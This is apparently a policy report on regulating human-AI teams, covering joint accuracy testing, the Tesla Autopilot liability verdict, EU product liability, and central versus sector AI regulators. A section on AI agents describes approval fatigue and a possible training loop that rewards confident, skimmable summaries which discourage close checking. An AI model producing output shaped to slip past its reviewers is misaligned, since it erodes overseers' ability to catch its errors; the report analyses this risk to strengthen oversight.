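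Accuracy is also the wrong way to judge some of the roles a person might play. Crootof and colleagues list nine, and correcting the algorithm's errors is only one of them. A person might also explain a decision, treat the people it affects with dignity, accept responsibility for it, or deliberately slow the process down. A judge might stay in charge of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because defendants have a claim to a human decision. A test of joint accuracy would count the judge's involvement as a defect. Other people may be kept in the process mainly to protect their jobs, and an accuracy test would rightly reveal any harm they caused. The organisation should therefore have to state why a person is involved before anyone measures the team's performance.

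### Objections to "team" as a legal category

A court may struggle to decide what counts as a human-AI team if researchers cannot agree on it. Hughes and Habli find the published definitions too abstract to distinguish an AI that "acts as a team member" from one that is a tool. While selecting studies for their review, they removed 111 of 252 papers because these called any system with people and AI in it a team and did not describe the arrangement further. A law that depended on the word "team" would give manufacturers a reason to call their products tools whenever the rule was expensive to follow.

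A team requirement could avoid depending on the word "team" by applying whenever a person uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone else. The AI Act already lists high-risk uses, so the only new question would be whether a person relies on the output. EU air traffic rules also do without the word "team" by including staff and procedures in their definition of a system.

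Another objection is that performance depends heavily on the task and the workplace. A hospital with experienced radiologists and short queues may do well with a device that causes trouble elsewhere. This is a good argument against a single national pass mark, but it also strengthens the case for local checks, because a manufacturer's test in one hospital cannot show how the device will perform in another.

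Local checks are limited by small numbers of cases, however. Suppose a hospital sees 100 brain bleeds a year and its team catches 90 of them. The team's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. That range covers nearly the whole gap between the weaker and stronger teams in the earlier invented example, so a small hospital could collect data for a year and still not know which kind of team it had. Hospitals could pool their results, but a rule requiring each one to prove its own accuracy every year would often produce unreliable results.

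Opponents can also point to the rules that already apply to the radiologist, the hospital and the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of certain medical devices to show through human-factors testing that the intended users can use them effectively. Officials may be able to get such a test by using their existing powers more fully, which would be quicker than passing a law. But these powers mostly cover the device before it is sold, not how a hospital later staffs the work.

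The FAA reasonably objects to treating AI as a colleague, but drafters can address this by leaving out the word "teammate". A rule can regulate how a person and a system work together without treating the system as a colleague or giving it duties of its own.

### The alternatives to a binding rule

The table compares five ways of dealing with the risk that radiologists read scans worse with the device than without it.

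| Option | What would happen in the hospital | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Existing regulators deal with the radiologist and the device separately | No extra cost | Nobody has to look for a joint failure |
| Guidance | A regulator recommends testing radiologists with the device | Quick to write and easy to revise | Hospitals under pressure can ignore it |
| Voluntary assurance | The hospital chooses a test and may publish the result | Fits local conditions | Careful hospitals are the likeliest to take part |
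| Liability after harm | An injured patient sues | Compensates victims and needs no inspectors | Acts late and depends on someone noticing the cause |
| Binding rule for high-risk uses | The hospital must produce evidence about the team | Reaches hospitals that would not volunteer | Costs money and may measure the wrong thing |

Leaving the law unchanged is sensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a team that writes advertising copy does badly, its employer will probably notice and has a strong reason to fix the problem. A hospital has reasons to improve too, but its patients suffer most of the harm from a missed bleed, and they can't compare hospitals by how well the staff work with AI.

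Guidance has already been tried to some extent, since the medical-device principle on human-AI teams dates from 2021. Experiments that also test the AI alone are still rare, so many organisations probably don't know what their staff add. But guidance is still useful for trying out methods before legislators make them compulsory.

A binding rule can be flexible. Crootof and colleagues describe three levels of detail in US law. The rail regulator writes precise design requirements into its regulations. The nuclear regulator keeps its regulations general and refers applicants to separate guidelines, which run to 563 pages. The FDA gives looser guidance still, asking for interfaces that are "logical and intuitive" and telling manufacturers to consider where people will use a device, since a room may be dark or noisy. The looser approach suits medicine better because hospitals differ more than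 train cabs do. But a loose rule leaves more to the inspector's judgement, and manufacturers may find it harder to tell whether they have complied.

### Liability after harm: the Tesla case

Courts already have to judge failures that involve both a person and an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but leaves the driver responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it, killing her and severely injuring him.

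McGee settled with the victims separately, so Tesla was the only defendant when the case reached a federal jury in Miami. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly claimed that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that the car should have braked for hazards outside its lane and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

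In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Express Tribune (2025) puts the total compensation at $129 million.

| Part of the award | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | About $42.6 million | Tesla |
| McGee's 67% of the compensation | About $86.4 million | Nobody under this judgment, because McGee was not a defendant |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Tesla |

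Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, and more than four-fifths of it is punishment.

Tesla (2025) moved to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the car was not defective and that the company had given extensive warnings. The trial judge refused the motion in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The cut would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber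 of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

Unless the appeal succeeds, the verdict shows that liability can cover failures in how a person and a system work together. The jury blamed the driver more than the manufacturer but did not let the driver's carelessness excuse the design. This is a better outcome than Elish's crumple zone idea would suggest. The plaintiffs' two main theories also concerned how the driver and the car worked together, since both were about preventing predictable misuse.

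But the case also shows that liability can't fully replace a rule. The verdict came more than six years after the crash. It also helped a bystander, whereas most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Marquette University Law School points out that in most US states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have recovered nothing. Its *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. A manufacturer can therefore sell a system that people predictably misuse and pay little when the user is hurt.

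Business groups object that such verdicts punish innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, because McGee had overridden the driver-assistance features and was steering and pressing the accelerator. It adds that the missing features were not standard then and could have created new dangers, such as sudden braking for nonexistent hazards. The Chamber warns that companies may leave out a safety feature if including it exposes them to claims that they should have added others. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

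These groups represent or support businesses that would benefit from lower damages, but they are right that the outcome was hard to predict. That unpredictability is also a reason to prefer a clear rule made in advance. Under a rule like the driver monitoring requirement in UN Regulation 171, a manufacturer does not have to guess what a jury will think several years later.

Liability would probably work less well for the haemorrhage device than for the car. The crash had an obvious victim and moment of failure. If a radiologist misses a bleed, the patient may never learn that the device gave a low score, and no one could tell from a single case whether the score changed the radiologist's mind.

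### Changes to product liability in the EU

The EU has made it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Its revised 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

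Unlike the court in Florida, the Directive also does not let a manufacturer pay a victim less because someone else contributed to the harm, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from that person. On the Florida jury's findings, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the whole $129 million in compensation, not $42.6 million. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

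This should encourage manufacturers to think harder about how people use their products, but it doesn't resolve much of the scan example. The claim still requires a defect, and a device that misses a faint bleed within its published error rate may not be defective. The Directive also applies to manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, not to a hospital that only uses the device. Because the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, a claim against the hospital depends on national law. If the radiologist followed normal practice, the patient might have no good claim against anyone.

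Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, would go further and shift liability from the people who use AI to those who make the decisions behind it. The article notes that contracts limiting liability can distance companies from the harm their products cause. Shifting liability would make it harder to leave a radiologist with the blame for an AI system's failure. But liability would still apply only after someone was harmed and traced the harm to the system.

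### Agents that act faster than people can check

The haemorrhage device gives one score for each scan, and a radiologist has time to consider it. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction, can produce far more than a person can review. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read 3,000 referral letters a day and book appointments by urgency. A member of staff who spends two minutes on each booking can check 240 in an eight-hour day, or 8% of them, which leaves the other 92% unchecked.

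*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make good oversight very difficult. Users have to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences of each step. Many agents ask for permission as they work, and people who receive one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests closely. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests.

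Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing an agent weakens the skills needed to oversee it. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing the work themselves, so they become worse at spotting its mistakes. Developers may then add to the problem by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could favour such summaries over ones that prompt closer checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their evidence that people lose skills includes users' own accounts and early studies. This is enough to justify monitoring, but it doesn't show how fast skills decline.

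If they are right, component rules will become less adequate. Testing the agent alone would not show whether staff still read its requests after three hours, and testing the staff alone would not show how many requests they face. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses and clearer displays, and employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI. They complain that users carry almost the whole burden of oversight. A team requirement could make the employer and the developer share it.

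The opposite view is that better agents will soon make human oversight unnecessary, so rules about it will quickly go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) can remove the need for oversight. They add that training on people's preferences will not solve the problem if those people are too tired or trusting to notice mistakes.

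This is a good reason not to abandon oversight now, but it does not show that people will always improve the results. The arithmetic for the haemorrhage device showed that a reviewer can make a very accurate system worse. A permanent rule that a person must approve every step could then make the service slower and less accurate.

The person's role may also change rather than disappear. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people "in command", who make high-level decisions about how a system works. In the hospital, staff might stop approving individual bookings and instead set the rules for urgent cases, check a random sample of bookings and decide when to switch the agent off. The team would still exist, but a regulator would need to examine those decisions rather than how quickly someone clicks "approve".

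Another option is for people to review decisions only on appeal, as Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, much as higher courts review only some cases. This would save experts' time, and it suits decisions that people can recognise as wrong, such as a refused benefit. It would protect patients less well in the booking example, because someone whose referral the agent wrongly marked as routine may not know there is anything to appeal.

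Agents therefore make team rules more urgent where an organisation or a law still relies on a person to catch errors, because that person's job is getting harder. The rules are unnecessary where the organisation no longer relies on anyone to catch errors and can show that the agent is safe enough alone. It is dangerous for an organisation to claim that people are checking the agent's work when they see little of it, as when a hospital tells patients that staff check the bookings but staff see only 8% of them.

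### A test for when a team rule is justified

These arguments support a binding team requirement in some cases but not for every use of AI at work. An official could decide by asking five questions:

1. Could a wrong decision seriously harm someone's safety or rights?
2. Does the case for using the system rely on a person's judgement to keep it safe or fair?
3. Do tests of the person and the AI separately leave real doubt about how they perform together?
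4. Would that doubt remain if regulators enforced existing rules fully and the provider made any obvious improvement to the design?
5. Can someone measure the joint result at a reasonable cost, and can the organisation that has the duty act on what it finds?

A binding rule is justified if the answer to all five questions is yes. The table applies them to the haemorrhage device, the booking agent and the system that recommends a cruising altitude in the aviation example.

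| Question | Haemorrhage device | Booking agent | Cruising-altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm? | Yes | Yes, if it delays urgent care | Unlikely |
| Reliance on a person? | Yes | Only if the hospital counts staff checks as a safeguard | Yes |
| Doubt about joint performance? | Yes | Yes, where staff do the checking | Some |
| Doubt remains under existing rules? | Yes, once the hospital starts using it | Probably | Probably not |
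| Measurable and fixable? | Yes, if hospitals pool results | Yes, by auditing bookings that nobody checked | Yes |
| Suitable response | Binding team requirement | Rules on the agent, plus a team requirement if the hospital relies on staff checks | Existing rules and guidance |

The answers can change. If the hospital stopped counting staff checks as a safeguard, the booking agent would no longer need a team requirement but would need much stronger evidence of its own accuracy. If an airline began using the altitude adviser in emergencies, the pilot would have less time to question its advice, and the harm could be severe.

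The third question will often be the hardest, because few organisations have tested the person, the AI and the two together. An official can reasonably wait for evidence when little is at stake. But when a mistake could kill someone, waiting would favour organisations that had never run these tests. The official could instead require one well-designed study before deciding on a permanent rule, paid for by the organisations that rely on the person as a safeguard. If the separate results for the person and the AI predicted the team's results well enough, rules for each component would be sufficient for that use.

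## Choosing between a central AI regulator and sector regulators

If an official requires a hospital to show how well its radiologists read scans with the haemorrhage device, the official must also choose which regulator will check. A health regulator knows how hospitals work but may have few staff who understand AI, and a central AI regulator would probably have the reverse problem. Debates about this choice often treat several changes as one, although a country can make them separately.

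### Four meanings of centralisation

| What becomes central | What changes | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The law | One set of AI duties covers many sectors | The EU's AI Act |
| The regulator | One body enforces AI rules in every sector | A UK parliamentary committee's proposal |
| The level of government | National rules displace state or local ones | A draft bill in the US Congress |
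| International rules | Several countries accept common rules or monitoring | A proposal led by Finland and Norway |

A country can have any of these without the others. The EU has one AI law but relies on many national authorities to enforce much of it. The US Congress could override state AI laws without creating an AI regulator.

International rules can also come from organisations that cover a single sector, as UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance and the IMDRF's principles for medical devices did. An official can therefore want common international rules for human-AI teams and still oppose a central AI regulator.

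A single UK law on AI in all sectors would cover healthcare and education, which Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run for themselves. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an appraisal of the government's 2023 white paper, explains that Westminster would have to base such a law on powers it has kept, such as data protection, get the devolved governments' consent, or break a constitutional convention by going ahead without it. A UK-wide duty on hospitals to test how well their radiologists work with AI could run into this problem.

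### The case for a central regulator

The most common argument is that regulators cannot find enough people who understand AI. In *AI regulation*, a response to the UK white paper, Krook, Downer and colleagues (2023) report that regulators at a May 2023 workshop said they were short of technical experts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) made the same point, noting that the government had allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade. Early in 2026, Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* still found that some regulators lacked the resources and expertise to deal with AI meaningfully.

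A central regulator could bring scarce specialists together, but it would not increase their number. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Regulating human-AI teams also requires different expertise from evaluating models, such as knowing how to design a fair test of radiologists using a device or a crew using a cockpit assistant. Human factors specialists have done similar work in aviation and nuclear power for decades. The shortage is therefore a better argument for centralising checks on models than checks on teams.

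Another argument for a central regulator is consistency. Krook and colleagues warn that organisations in different sectors may be treated unequally if each regulator interprets the same principles in its own way. A company that sells one assistant to hospitals and power stations would have good reason to want a single method for measuring how often users accept wrong advice. It would have less reason to want a single pass mark, because a missed alarm in a power station and a missed bleed in a hospital have different consequences. A central body could publish the method and let each sector regulator set the pass mark.

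Gaps between regulators are harder to fix without some central action. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes UK law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. The committee also objects that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A single hospital, or even a health regulator, may have little power to make a large foreign developer hand over information. A central regulator acting for every sector would have more power to do so.

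Regulators told the committee that their powers cover how organisations use AI. Computer Weekly reported that the communications, data protection and equality regulators cannot approve or refuse a new AI product. Committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to pharmaceuticals and said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The comparison supports giving a regulator the power to refuse new AI products. But a medicines regulator is a sector regulator, and approving a drug does not show whether nurses on a particular ward give it correctly.

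The strongest argument for a central body is that organisations in many fields use the same general-purpose models. Suppose a developer updates a model that drafts radiology reports, ranks alarms in a chemical plant and marks school essays. Without a central body, three regulators might each have to discover the change and test it, if those regulators exist and have the staff. A central body could test the new version once and warn the others. The Tony Blair Institute's paper proposed a similar role for the UK's AI Safety Institute, which would share its tools, its access to models and information from developers with sector regulators.

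### The case against a central regulator

Opponents mainly argue that a central regulator would know too little about the settings where people use AI. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* points out that the risks depend heavily on context, so an AI system that informs high-risk medical decisions needs much closer scrutiny than one that manages a supply chain. The argument is even stronger for human-AI teams, because the same device can give different results in two hospitals.

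A single law can also be slow to change. The EU had to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models before the draft had passed. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mostly bought itself time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a postponement does not fix.

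But sector rules can be slow too. Bird & Bird found that years of discussion had produced no binding changes to UK medical-device rules to deal with AI, and EASA's general requirements for AI in aviation are still a proposal. Speed probably depends less on who regulates than on how much detail the legislature writes into the law. Regulators can revise guidance quickly, but *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* notes that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it.

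Duplication is a drawback of a central regulator, which would normally join the existing regulators, not replace them. A UK hospital that uses the haemorrhage device must already follow rules on devices, professional conduct, personal data and workplace safety. Even in the EU, the central law has to fit around sector laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists two other laws that the 2026 amendments changed along with the AI Act: the EU's main aviation safety law and a law on machinery.

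Centralisation also means that one failure affects every sector. When technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, the EU postponed the duties for both recruitment software and medical devices. The EU's existing safety rules for air traffic control did not depend on those standards.

Capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees, poses a similar risk. A company that won over a single AI regulator would gain in every market, but winning over the medical regulator would not help it with the aviation regulator. Separate regulators give less protection against pressure from government, because a change of policy can reach a dozen of them at once. Bird & Bird describe how UK policy moved from expecting regulators to enforce rules on AI to encouraging them to promote it. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial services,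 told firms that it would not pursue them every time something went wrong with AI.

### The EU: one law, with enforcement divided

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

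The 2026 amendments extended the Office's supervision beyond models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group of companies developed both. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. However, the European Parliament's summary of the amendments says that national authorities should keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that national authorities will supervise systems in these cases instead of the Office.

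This division suits the supervision of models but fits human-AI teams poorly. Suppose a hospital buys a referral-booking agent from the company that developed its underlying model. The AI Office would supervise the agent, unless the exception for sector supervision applied. If a software firm had built an identical agent on another company's model, a national authority would supervise it. In both cases, staff would check bookings the same way and be just as likely to miss an urgent referral.

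National authorities will do much of the supervision of high-risk systems, including checking the organisations that use them, and many were late to prepare. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU therefore has a central office with strong powers over models, but the authorities that would check a hospital's duties under Article 26 are less developed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission also faces criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

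### The UK: sector regulators and no AI bill

The UK has no general AI law and no AI regulator. Existing regulators apply existing law within their own fields. In November 2025 a government minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended this approach in Parliament, saying it lets regulators tailor their response to each context.

Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more regulation. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's rules for the most capable models, including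 the lack of a legal right to test models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt a model's deployment. This committee did not think one approach would be enough, and suggested combining targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The ten gaps mostly concern developers' conduct and the state's powers over them. Parliament could close them all without finding out how accurately a hospital's radiologists read scans with AI. A central regulator designed around the most capable models would probably give human-AI teams little attention unless the law required it to.

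The UK government has not committed to a general AI bill. In September 2026 a spokesperson warned that current rules might become inadequate as AI grew more capable (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). By December ministers wanted an international agreement first, which they hope to advance when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a dedicated AI law because UK-only restrictions could limit the country's access to advanced models (IBTimes UK, *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law*, 2026).

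Reynolds's argument is somewhat persuasive against strict duties on foreign developers, who could sell elsewhere. It is much less persuasive against a team requirement, which would mainly bind the hospital. A developer loses little if a hospital has to measure its radiologists' results, although it might object if the hospital also needed confidential information about the model.

In October 2026 the UK government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passed the clause, the UK would have central powers over AI developers without a general AI law or an AI regulator.

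### The Health and Safety Executive

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, is the best example of how an existing regulator can cover AI. The law it enforces sets goals and leaves employers to decide how to meet them, so it applies whatever technology they use. The HSE expects employers to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work, and to reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It wants employers eventually to manage AI like any other risk.

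This approach could already reach some human-AI teams. If a chemical plant introduced an AI assistant that ranked alarms, the plant's risk assessment should arguably cover what happens when the assistant is wrong and the operator trusts it. In 2026/27 the HSE plans to study how leaving mental work to a tool (cognitive offloading) affects people's performance in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. It also plans new guidance on how safety law applies to AI.

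However, a general goal gives an employer little idea of what evidence to produce. A plant could write that "trained operators review all recommendations" and an inspector might accept it, even though nobody had measured how often those operators caught a wrong ranking. The HSE's research could show inspectors what evidence to ask for.

The HSE also shows how a sector regulator can borrow central expertise. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, supported the HSE's research on AI at sites where a major accident could happen. The HSE has also worked with the nuclear and environmental regulators on trials of AI in nuclear installations, and belongs to a network of health and safety regulators that discusses AI. The better-known Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum includes only the competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators. None of them specialises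 in hospitals, aircraft or industrial control rooms, although Krook and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the MHRA should join.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper opposed turning the AI Safety Institute itself into a regulator because developers might then trust it and co-operate with it less. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that developers will give access to a new model or disclose an incident. For human-AI teams, the AI Safety Institute could remain an adviser as long as another body had the power to demand the information the AI Safety Institute needs.

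### The United States: which laws would a federal rule displace?

In the United States, the argument over centralisation is mostly about pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to propose a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

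Congress can go further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)) and require audits of the leading AI developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

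The draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), which could affect state rules for human-AI teams. States license doctors, and many require them to check a database of dispensed drugs before prescribing opioids. In some states the database also displays an algorithm's risk score for the patient. These laws would probably survive because they concern medical practice rather than AI development. A state rule that made hospitals test radiologists with the haemorrhage device might survive for the same reason. But if the state also made the manufacturer supply test cases or redesign the display, the manufacturer could argue that the rule regulated AI development. Team requirements are unusually exposed to this kind of dispute when they impose duties on both the hospital and the manufacturer.

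The November 2026 elections, which the Democrats won, did not settle the matter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Any federal bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until one becomes law, an official who wants a requirement for human-AI teams in the United States can work through existing federal agencies, such as the FAA and FDA, or through the states.

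### China and the international debate

China, though a centralised state, has regulated AI by application rather than through a single AI law. Measures for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, followed in 2023 by measures for synthetic media and generative AI. These rules mainly concern online services for the public, so they apply more readily to a consumer chatbot than to AI used on a hospital ward. Rules organised by type of AI can be targeted quickly at a new product, but they suit human-AI teams badly because the same type of AI can work with a surgeon, a recruiter or a teenager.

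The best-known academic treatment of the international question is *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), who looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes. They found that a central organisation could gain political power and save countries the cost of taking part in many separate forums, but could also be slow and brittle. It would also have to choose between strict rules, which put countries off joining, and rules weak enough to attract everyone, which may achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

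Finland and Norway are leading an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that the United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Without the United States, where many leading developers are based, a monitoring body would have limited access to those developers' models.

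The advice to choose a coherent set of issues suggests that international work on human-AI teams should happen within each sector. Pilots of many nationalities fly the same aircraft, and manufacturers sell the same medical devices in many countries. Aviation and medical regulators already have forums where they can agree on test methods. A new world body for AI would be more useful for tracking dangerous models than for deciding how to test a radiologist working with AI.

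### What the public prefers

Some supporters of central or international regulation appeal to public opinion. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. Varying these features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

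Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these gaps were about a quarter as large.

Preferences varied by country, which the averages don't show. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Participants in five of the countries favored international rules, but the Chinese preferred national rules and the Americans had no clear preference. Participation by China and the US would matter most to an international regulator.

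The experiment also found that people preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in workplaces. The workplace result is the closest to the question of human-AI teams, and it gives little support to the claim that the public demands external regulation of them. However, the questions were about AI at work in general, and people might answer differently about a hospital where they could be the patient.

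Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people prefer one AI regulator or several sector regulators. Someone who wants governments to put safety first could reasonably choose either, so the experiment cannot settle that choice.

### What a central body could know about a cockpit, a ward and a control room

Regulating a human-AI team requires knowing how the AI behaves, what the people do with it, and what the outcome was. A central body would be well placed to learn how the AI behaves but badly placed to learn the rest. The table applies this to the radiologist and the device, the airline crew with a diversion assistant, and the invented chemical plant.

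| Setting | What a central AI body could find out | What it would need others to tell it | Regulator closest to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Whether an update makes the assistant argue more persuasively for a bad airport | Whether tired crews notice, and how much time they have to object | Aviation regulator |
| Hospital ward | Whether the device misses faint bleeds more often on some scanners | Whether radiologists catch those misses on a night shift, and what the patients turned out to have | Several health and device regulators |
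| Control room | Whether the assistant ranks unfamiliar alarms badly | How many screens each operator watches, and which alarms they have learned to ignore | HSE, in Great Britain |

Moving responsibility for human-AI teams in the cockpit to a central AI regulator would gain very little. The aviation regulator already oversees the aircraft, the crew's licences and the airline's operations, and it can use simulators to watch how crews handle a bad recommendation without endangering anyone. Even the AI Act leaves detailed duties to aviation's own rules. A central body could still help by warning the aviation regulator when a model changes.

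The ward is a harder case because no UK regulator checks the radiologist and the device together. A new AI regulator given that job would have to get patients' eventual diagnoses from hospitals and would need clinicians to interpret them, so it would depend on the same health bodies whose gap it was meant to fill. Krook and colleagues suggest that one regulator should lead on each case and keep the others informed. Naming a lead health regulator for clinical human-AI teams would address the gap more directly than creating an AI regulator, and probably sooner.

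The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already covers the control room's equipment, work and staff, but its inspectors may not know how a new type of model fails. A central technical body could give them that knowledge and leave the decision to the HSE.

One good reason not to leave everything to sector regulators is that a regulator that has worked with an industry for decades may share its assumptions, such as that a trained professional will notice when a machine is wrong. The experiments on clinicians suggest that this assumption is often wrong. A central body collecting results from medicine, aviation and industry could see the same mistake in all three and press each regulator to test for it. Krook and colleagues also propose a central system for reporting AI problems, similar to the UK's Yellow Card scheme for medicines and medical devices. Like incident reporting under the AI Act,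 it would probably miss errors that nobody notices.

### Teams with no sector regulator

Leaving team requirements to sector regulators works only if the sector has a regulator with the necessary powers. UK schools do not meet this condition. The Tony Blair Institute's paper gives educational technology as an example of a field with no regulator, and a witness told a UK Parliament inquiry in October 2025 that education regulators' remits do not explicitly cover the use of technology in schools. If a teacher relies on software that wrongly flags an essay as machine-written, the pupil may face a serious penalty, but nobody has a clear duty to check how often teachers notice such errors.

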